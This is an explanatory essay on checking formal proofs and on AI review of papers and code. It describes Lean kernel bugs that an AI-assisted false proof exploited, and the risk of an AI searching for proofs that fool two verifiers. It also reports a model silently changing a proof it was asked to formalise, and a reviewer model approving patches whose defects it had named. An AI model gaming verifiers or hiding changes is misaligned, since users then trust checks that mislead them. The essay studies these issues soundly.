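An author can also cheat by assuming what she is supposed to prove. Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, and it has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. A tool called comparator automates the check. The person who wants the proof specifies the statement and the permitted axioms, and comparator tests whether the submitted file proves exactly that statement using only those axioms. Lean's published sample settings permit three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

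The kernel itself can still have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers had to fix two serious ones within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July, a malicious program could use this bug to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where simpler ways to cheat already existed. Comparator was not vulnerable.

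The second bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.) The disproof contained no `sorry`, but exploited a place where the kernel failed to check part of a definition. The Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July confirm that the bug also worked against comparator.

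Users who want more protection can recheck a proof with a second, independently written kernel. The main alternative, nanoda, checked the part that the official kernel had skipped, but the false disproof still passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. The developers' postmortem, which a forum user quotes at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, concludes that a second kernel still helps, since the false proof needed a different bug in each program to pass both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had adapted the relevant code from that kernel.

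That conclusion seems right for honest authors, who are unlikely to hit either bug by accident, but it is less reassuring if an AI is looking for weaknesses. If two kernels each wrongly accept one bad proof in a million, and their failures are random and independent, both will accept only one in a trillion. However, a system that can submit as many proofs as it likes can search for one that both accept. Kumar thought the overlap with the nanoda bug was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of it. Lean's manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

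Kernels are at least easy to test. The Lean Kernel Arena runs competing kernels on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how many invalid ones they accept. This resembles the planted-error tests given to medical referees, except that anyone can repeat it after every update. Rechecking is also fast. In the Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel checks Lean's main library of mathematics in 34 minutes, and nanoda, a competing kernel, takes 16.

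### OpenAI's mathematics

Companies now use formal proofs to support results that few people could referee. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal model. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each came with a formal proof. OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and published a written proof and a Lean proof.

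*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares a written proof with its Lean version and finds that some of the written claims are stronger than anything in the Lean code. For example, to bound the first $m$ derivatives of a certain solution, the written proof uses $m + 4$ derivatives of the input, while the Lean proof needs $m + 5$. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

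They also give a small example of how this can happen. Let $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$. It is true that $p(x) \geq 0$ whenever $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of this that wrongly factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ (which is −1 at $x = 0$, while $p(0)$ is 1) and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without flagging the change, and produced a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could have concluded that her own argument was right.

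Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like other worst-case results, this doesn't show that translating a particular paper is hard. Their comparison of the two Navier–Stokes proofs is more useful evidence, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound in her own work is relying on something that Lean never checked.

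On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors. It promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

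The first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problem, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it.

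Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the error rate, because hardly anyone can have read most of the manuscripts carefully by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that have no Lean version. Mathematicians, or AI systems that grade ordinary prose, must check those proofs.

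Some mathematicians can't get that far. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A kernel is especially valuable here because it can check a proof that nobody understands, but someone still has to understand the statement and judge whether it is new or interesting.

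A formal proof also helps only if other people can run the check. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. According to the Hindustan Times, the company kept all 1,147 pages of the proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, so outsiders could not examine it.

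### Verified programs

Programmers use the same method to prove that software meets its specification. In 2009, a team in Sydney completed a formal proof for seL4, the innermost part of an operating system. The proof covers about 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C. seL4's specification takes up almost 5,000 lines, whereas Kepler's conjecture fits on one. A mistake anywhere in the specification could make the proof guarantee the wrong behaviour. The original proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, worked correctly. It did not cover information leaks through the timing of operations, which attackers can exploit on many processors.

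CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original allows. In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler, but the errors in CompCert were all outside the verified part. One came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits to store a number, and the description left out that limit, so CompCert could produce instructions with numbers that didn't fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one.

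A proof may also cover only part of a product sold as "verified". The security firm Symbolic Software says in its *Cryspen Series* (2026) that in February it published five new vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified code. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, but both claims can be true, because a library can combine verified and unverified code, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one.

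## Do AI reviewers beat experts at finding errors in scientific papers?

Few scientific papers come with a formal proof, so checking one still mostly means reading it closely and judging its claims. Scientists now rate criticisms from the best AI reviewers about as highly as those from good referees. It is harder to tell whether AI reviewers find more errors than human experts, because most tests on papers with known errors have not included human reviewers.

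### How scientists rated the criticisms

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues published one of the most detailed comparisons so far. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own referees, and the rest came from AI reviewers built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers worked from the version of each manuscript that the referees had seen, with its supplementary files and any submitted code. They could also search the web, but not the publishers' sites, where they might have found the final paper or the referees' reports. (The models may still have seen some of these in training, since the earliest papers came out in 2020.)

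For each criticism, a scientist first judged whether it was correct and clearly stated. If it was, she rated its significance from 0 to 2. If she rated it above 0, she judged whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
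| Top-rated referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. On this measure, only GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated referee by a statistically significant margin. Between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the top-rated referee's, but the AI reviewers made up for this because their correct criticisms were more often important.

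The scientists also agreed least about the significance of the criticisms. For 27 of the papers, two scientists rated the same criticisms independently. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but gave the same significance score only 60% of the time. The scientists could probably also tell which criticisms came from AI, because those had a fixed format with quotations and comments.

When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the top-rated referee's in 49% of cases. This is a strong result for GPT-5.2, because the top-rated referee was usually the best of three.

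### What the score leaves out

Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the referees had no limit and made about nine on average. They describe the limit as a handicap for the AI reviewers, but it may have helped them, because a reviewer who reports only the five most serious problems doesn't lower her average rating by pointing out typos. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms by top-rated referees and 259 by GPT-5.2 (both totals count some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated them). An editor who wanted as many useful criticisms as possible would have done better with a top-rated referee.

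A high score per criticism also doesn't show high recall. Someone who makes one excellent criticism and misses ten fatal flaws would score 100%.

Kim and colleagues had no complete list of the errors in the 78 papers they used to build PeerReview Bench, so the benchmark relies on the referees' best criticisms. It measures recall as the share of those criticisms that an AI reviewer also makes. With the five-criticism limit, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, at 39%. Raising the limit to fifteen increased GPT-5.4's recall from 27% to 42%, so the lower limit had kept the model from reporting some of what it could find. But an AI reviewer gets no credit for a serious flaw that every referee missed. Even another referee might not score well, because referees of the same paper rarely make the same criticisms.

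The benchmark's precision scores are less reliable because they come from an AI grader instead of the scientists, and the grader seems lenient. It gave full marks to 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had given them to 60%.

### New criticisms and repeated ones

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were about issues that none of the paper's referees had raised. The scientists judged 82% of these correct and gave full marks to 48%. An editor who added one AI reviewer to a panel of referees would therefore get some new and mostly valid points.

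A second or third AI reviewer would add less, because AI reviewers often repeat one another. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, but in 3% of pairs from two human referees.

The AI reviewers' shorter lists exaggerate this contrast. Two reviewers who make the same four points match on 4 of 16 pairs of points, or 25%, while two who make the same nine points match on 9 of 81, or 11%. Even allowing for that, the AI reviewers were much more alike than the referees. They weren't identical, though, since one AI reviewer made 27% of a referee's criticisms and all three together made 46%. An editor who replaced the panel with these three would lose more than half of the referees' points.

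The scientists' written comments describe 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 complained that outsiders couldn't reproduce a particle physics analysis because the paper left out some settings. An expert answered that CERN keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. AI reviewers also made excessive demands, or complained that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for doing so. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models losing track of earlier material when working through many long files.

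The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods, and for reading the submitted code. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's central formula with its algorithm and code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The expert who rated the criticism was impressed, and admitted to not doing such checks regularly because they take so long.

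### Planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured recall directly by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them in June 2026. Gemini 3 Flash found 36 in March, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found 30 in June. Running the same model several times didn't find more errors, but the different systems together found 93.

No human reviewers took this test. The BMJ's reviewers found about 30% of the major errors in their own test, but the papers and errors were different, so we can't conclude from the two figures that GPT-5.5 is better. The person who plants the errors decides how hard they are to find. Litvak's first set was too easy for the models, so he made the errors subtler until the test distinguished between the systems.

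The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of its preregistration (the plan that researchers file before collecting data) and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, so a careful referee would ask about them.

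Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, while finding its 71 errors. The remaining comments could be about real flaws in the original papers, or they could be wrong. Pooling makes this problem worse, because the eleven systems in his results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers. An editor would have to sort through about 364 per paper, many of them duplicates.

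Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from other fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics, and found almost the same recall. Their best system used GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from the University of Chicago that goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. It found 71.6% of the errors in a set of 24 papers, while GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found 59.8%. Pooling the results from OpenAIReview with six different models raised recall to 83.3%.

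The best system found 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis, but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. Some of those changes may not have been errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. Most of the doubtful ones were numerical changes or claims about data.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then tested how many twelve AI systems could find. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the originals. With long instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. With a one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% in astrophysics. Two smaller open models specialised for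 reviewing found less than 3% in either field. Because the results varied so widely, a claim that "AI reviewers" beat experts means little unless it names the system.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which found 71% of the astrophysics errors and 77% of the machine-learning errors. It combines several models with programs that check calculations, and it retrieves the cited papers. In astrophysics, it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models' training covered that literature better.

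To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues ran the systems on copies without planted errors. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, but that rate covers only clear claims of error, not vaguer complaints. AI models and programs, rather than experts, decided which of those claims were false. The mathematical claims were checked by the mathematics module of Skepthical, one of the systems being tested, so that check was hardly independent.

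This last study appeared in November 2026, but none of the three tested a model released since September. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so current models may well do better.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes an audit of 50 contradictions that GPT-4.1 had written into papers. Human raters judged that 34% didn't fit naturally into the surrounding text, so an AI reviewer might notice the odd wording without understanding the error. Nguyen and colleagues used one model to write the errors they planted and another to filter them, and they warn that this may have produced errors that are especially easy for AI reviewers to notice.

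Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues looked for real errors instead. In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), they used a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries, and reported an average of 4.7 per paper. One paper, for example, gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it contained about 0.3 million.

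Experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The experts were the study's own authors, so they may have been generous. They judged that 86 of the confirmed mistakes might change a result or mislead readers, and that the rest were minor.

All of these papers had passed peer review, so the referees must have missed the confirmed mistakes or not bothered to report them. This is good evidence that AI reviewers can find errors that remain after expert review. It can't show whether AI reviewers find more errors than experts do, because Bianchi and colleagues had no count of the errors that referees had caught before publication. When they planted 90 errors in five of their own earlier papers, the checker found only 60% of them.

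Older models did much worse on real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., May 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among them.

The rise from 21% to 71% in about a year doesn't measure improvement in AI reviewers alone, because the errors changed as well as the models. The errors in SPOT had got past the authors and often past referees too, so the easiest ones were probably already gone. Almost a third were duplicated images. In four attempts, o3 found none of these, but it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs. The later tests planted errors in text, formulas and numbers, which suit language models better.

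The precision figures aren't comparable either. Son and colleagues counted every reported error that wasn't on their list as a false alarm, and most of the papers had only one listed error. A checker that found that error and four other real ones would have a precision of 20%. Son and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the models found real errors outside the list, and their experts did find basic misunderstandings in the models' reports. But if published AI papers often contain several mistakes, as Bianchi and colleagues found, some of the reports counted as false alarms may have been right. Running a current model on the same 91 errors would measure progress better, although newer models' training data may include descriptions of these errors.

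### AI review at conferences and journals

Conferences and journals have started using AI reviewers without waiting for a test against experts. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference produced 22,977 AI reviews in the second half of 2025, in less than a day and for under a dollar each. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewers.

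The organisers received 5,834 responses to a survey of authors and committee members. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for identifying technical errors. They also considered the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed the AI review had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

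These are opinions about the reviews, and nobody checked how many of the technical errors were real. Authors wrote 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about reviews in general, this difference makes the AI reviews look better than they were. The preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members.

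AI reviewers already seem to do much of the verification, while people seem to still do most of the validation. Nguyen and colleagues compared comments by human reviewers and three AI systems on papers from two machine-learning conferences. The human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments, but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about experiments, mathematics and specific claims.

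The number of comments an AI makes on a paper is a rough guide to the paper's quality. Using OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on papers with poor scores, few citations or a rejection, and 16 on highly regarded ones. When Nguyen and colleagues paired weak papers with strong ones, the weak paper had more comments about 83% of the time. But even the strong papers averaged 16 comments, so an editor can't reject a paper just because it gets many.

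Authors can also use these tools before submitting a paper. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6 and analysed 1,360 reviews. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. An AI classifier attributed 39% of the dislikes to false alarms, the most common reason. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so the votes can't give a reliable estimate of precision.

According to Litvak, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced a partnership with Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, to add its assessments to the journal submission process. In June 2026, Refine.ink found 57 of the 100 planted errors in his benchmark at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 found 71 at about 30 cents. However, Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught. It was among the weakest at spotting errors in causal inference, which is central to much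 of empirical economics. The benchmark used ten psychology papers, so it is weak evidence of how Refine.ink would do on economics papers, but the journals could easily run a similar test.

Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reported that other groups' AI agents were finding errors in decades-old papers and reference databases. Experts had decades to find these errors, but few people have the time or a reason to recheck an old paper line by line. An AI agent can add a lot even if it is no better than an expert who did check.

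Comparing AI reviewers with human ones may become harder because many human reviewers now use AI. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, in which over half of the reviewers had used AI tools while reviewing papers, sometimes against the journal's or conference's rules. If a future study takes its human reviews from a journal's files, some of them may have been written with AI help.

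## Can AI review replace human code review?

Some software teams have gone further than the journals in handing review to AI. Programmers usually propose changes to a shared program through a pull request, which lets colleagues read and comment on the change before someone merges it. At the software company StrongDM, the instructions for AI agents say that code "must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

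Code is also a good place to compare AI reviewers with people, because running it can settle many disagreements about bugs.

### The case against mandatory human review

In June 2026, the computer scientist Monperrus argued that coding agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people. These agents are built on language models and can read, edit and run code by themselves. They can look for defects using the tests and the code's history, enforce the team's style and explain a change to anyone who asks. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for a response.

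Monperrus lists the team's shared awareness of how its code is changing as one of four purposes of review, but he never explains how agents would provide it. He admits that teams may lose the informal conversations in which people learn from one another, and suggests pair programming and mentoring as substitutes.

Most companies first tried having an agent write the code and a person approve it. Monperrus thinks this gives no real assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error in them, and a reviewer will usually approve them because they look right and the tests pass. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and reviewers get hastier. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code instead, and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

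He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. He also keeps it for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. At a bank or a hospital, these exceptions could cover much of the code.

The paper contains no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports. The best agents now fix more than 80% of these bugs, but fixing bugs is a different skill from judging someone else's fix. Monperrus cites studies from 2022 and 2023 to support the claim that AI comments are as good as those of trained reviewers. Those studies tested much weaker systems than today's agents.

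### Can human reviewers keep up?

He seems to be right about the workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. AI eventually wrote about 90% of the pull requests. At least one person reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, and an AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. If these figures cover the same periods, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

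Reviewers also approved about twice as many changes without comment. That fits the prediction that human review will become a formality, though reviewers may also say nothing because the change is fine or because the AI has already raised the problem. Other results from the same company fit the prediction less well, since they show that some reviewers were evidently still reading. People wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones, and those changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

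Open-source AI projects show a smaller decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%.

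*Level Up!*, based partly on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads, reports that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The developers use AI to write comments, but also to understand a change and decide which parts need their attention.

A company in this position could merge less code or assign more reviewers. Whether it can safely leave the reviewing to AI depends on which problems the AI misses.

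### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, so tests are an unreliable source of ground truth. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench containing 500 bug reports whose tests people have screened for fairness. The benchmark counts a bug as fixed if an agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) passes those tests. About a fifth of the top 30 agents' passing patches fail SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests that other researchers wrote for the same bugs.

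An AI reviewer would be especially useful if it could catch such patches. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested whether three Claude models could catch them (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026). The researchers used 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a popular framework for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, almost all because they failed the stricter tests. They classed the other 35 as correct.

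Each model reviewed every patch three times, once each at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. The model saw the bug report, the project's code and the patch. It could run the code and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the stricter tests. Shen and colleagues told it to reject a patch only if the patch failed to meet a requirement or had a defect that affected how the program worked, not for poor style.

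| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
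| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. About one in six Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. At that rate, review by Opus 5.5 at high effort would cut the share of merged patches that are wrong from about 17% to 9%, and about a third of the patches it rejected would be correct. That improvement is worth 12 cents a patch, but a team that relied on it would still merge many bugs.

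All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, though Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. For Opus, nearly all of the gain came between low and medium effort. The step to high effort raised the average cost by 27% and caught one more wrong patch. The smaller models kept improving. Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong patches, only two fewer than Opus at medium, for about 8% of the cost. They caught different ones in some cases, so together they would have stopped 34 of the 55. (Shen and colleagues had registered their plan in advance only for Opus, so the results for the other two models are exploratory.)

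Opus skipped its private reasoning in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews and approved all 18 patches. Twelve were correct and six were wrong. Approving patches with hardly any checking keeps the false alarm rate low, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise good code.

Sometimes a model noticed the defect and accepted the patch anyway. Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. At high effort, Opus named the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches but rejected only 22 of those 36. Someone who read its comments would therefore have learned about 14 defects that its verdicts let through. (AI models did this classification, and no person checked it.)

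### Were the patches really wrong?

Some of those acceptances may not have been mistakes. Suppose a user reports that a form crashes when she leaves the date empty. A patch that stops the crash fixes the problem she reported, but a stricter test might also check a date format she never mentioned. The SWE-ABS tests are derived from the official fix, so they can require behavior that the bug report doesn't describe.

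Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels after the reviews and changed 11 of them. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test depended on an implementation detail such as the name of a helper function, and three went from correct to wrong. They then used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether each bug report required the behaviour that the patch had failed to provide. Of the 55 wrong patches, it classified the missing behaviour as required for only 6, not required for 32, and unclear for 14. The remaining three had no failing test to judge.

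The result depends heavily on whether the doubtful patches are counted. At high effort, Opus accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%). Without the 32 doubtful ones, it accepted 8 of 23 (35%), and of the six that clearly broke a requirement, it accepted one (17%). Excluding the 32 also means that the benefit of high effort over low is no longer statistically clear for any model. It is hard to say which figure is most accurate, because one of the models under test sorted the patches and nobody checked its classifications.

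Weak tests accept wrong patches, and strict tests can reject correct ones. Labels based on either kind of test will give an AI reviewer a misleading score, so someone who understands what the user wanted needs to check them.

Remembering the official fix didn't seem to help Opus spot wrong patches. For 38 of 67 bugs, Opus could read the bug report alone and reproduce every line of the fix that the report didn't include, so it had probably seen those fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it remembered completely, and 31% for bugs whose fix it remembered only in part. It may have compared each patch with the fix it remembered instead of checking whether the patch worked. But the bugs whose fixes it remembered completely may also have been harder to review.

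Django is also only one project, in one programming language. Zax Shen develops a product that uses AI reviewers in this way, though the results do little to promote it.

The experiment included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would do better. Developers who know Django well might catch most of the wrong patches, or they might approve nearly all of them because the tests passed, as Monperrus would predict. Giving such developers the same 90 patches, and the time they normally spend on a review, would test his argument much more directly than anything he cites.

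### What developers do with AI suggestions

In real projects, developers act on a human reviewer's suggestion much more often than on an AI's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 specific code changes that AI reviewers proposed and 56.5% of the 25,673 that people proposed.

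That works out to about 14,600 adopted changes from AI and 14,500 from people. By this measure, AI reviewers contributed about as many useful changes as human reviewers, but developers also had to deal with about 73,000 AI suggestions they didn't use.

Some of the unused suggestions pointed to real problems. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 that had received a reply, and in 24% of cases the developer fixed the code in a different way. The suggested code was wrong in 29%, and in 16% it was unnecessary or the developer had already dealt with the problem. These reasons may not be typical, because about 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended without a reply. Human reviewers may also be choosier about what they suggest. They proposed replacement code in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers.

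AI reviewers also made different kinds of comments than people did. More than 95% of the AI comments were about defects or improvements to the code. When people reviewed code that other people had written, 31% of their comments tried to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something. People also made suggestions that passed on knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class. Developers adopted 76% of these, and AI reviewers made hardly any suggestions of this kind. Monperrus could reply that an agent can explain a change whenever someone asks. But a colleague's question can also reveal that the author hasn't thought about something, and the AI reviewers of 2025 seldom asked questions.

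His proposal also depends on the reviewing agent being independent of the one that wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which AI reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them an agent reviewed its own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that such records can't show whether the writer and the reviewer overlook the same defects, because nobody knows which defects the code contained. It suggests planting known defects and comparing reviewers built on the same model, related models and unrelated ones.

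### Are human comments a fair standard?

Researchers often score an AI reviewer by how many of the human reviewers' comments it also makes. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) collected 447 comments in which people asked for an improvement, then had ChatGPT-4 Turbo review the same code. It made the same recommendation in 45 cases (10%), or 103 (23%) if vague or partial matches are included.

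Of the human comments, 266 asked for refactoring, which means tidying the code without changing what it does. For instance, one reviewer wanted a setting's name to end in "DURATION" instead of "TIME". An AI reviewer that doesn't suggest such a change hasn't missed a bug. But ChatGPT also missed real bugs, including every mistake a person had spotted in the condition of an "if" statement.

ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that no person had made. Crupi and colleagues examined 292 of these and judged 115 meaningful, 68 not meaningful and 86 too general to act on. They felt unable to judge the other 23. If this sample is typical, ChatGPT made about 470 meaningful comments that the human reviewers hadn't, which is slightly more than the number of human comments in the study. In one case, it found a bug that the human reviewers had missed. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of website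 names if they got too long, but the second step overwrote the first list.

A score based on overlap gives the AI no credit for such discoveries, as in Kim and colleagues' benchmark for reviews of scientific papers. Interpreting the 10% also requires knowing how many of the comments a second human reviewer would have made, which Crupi and colleagues didn't measure.

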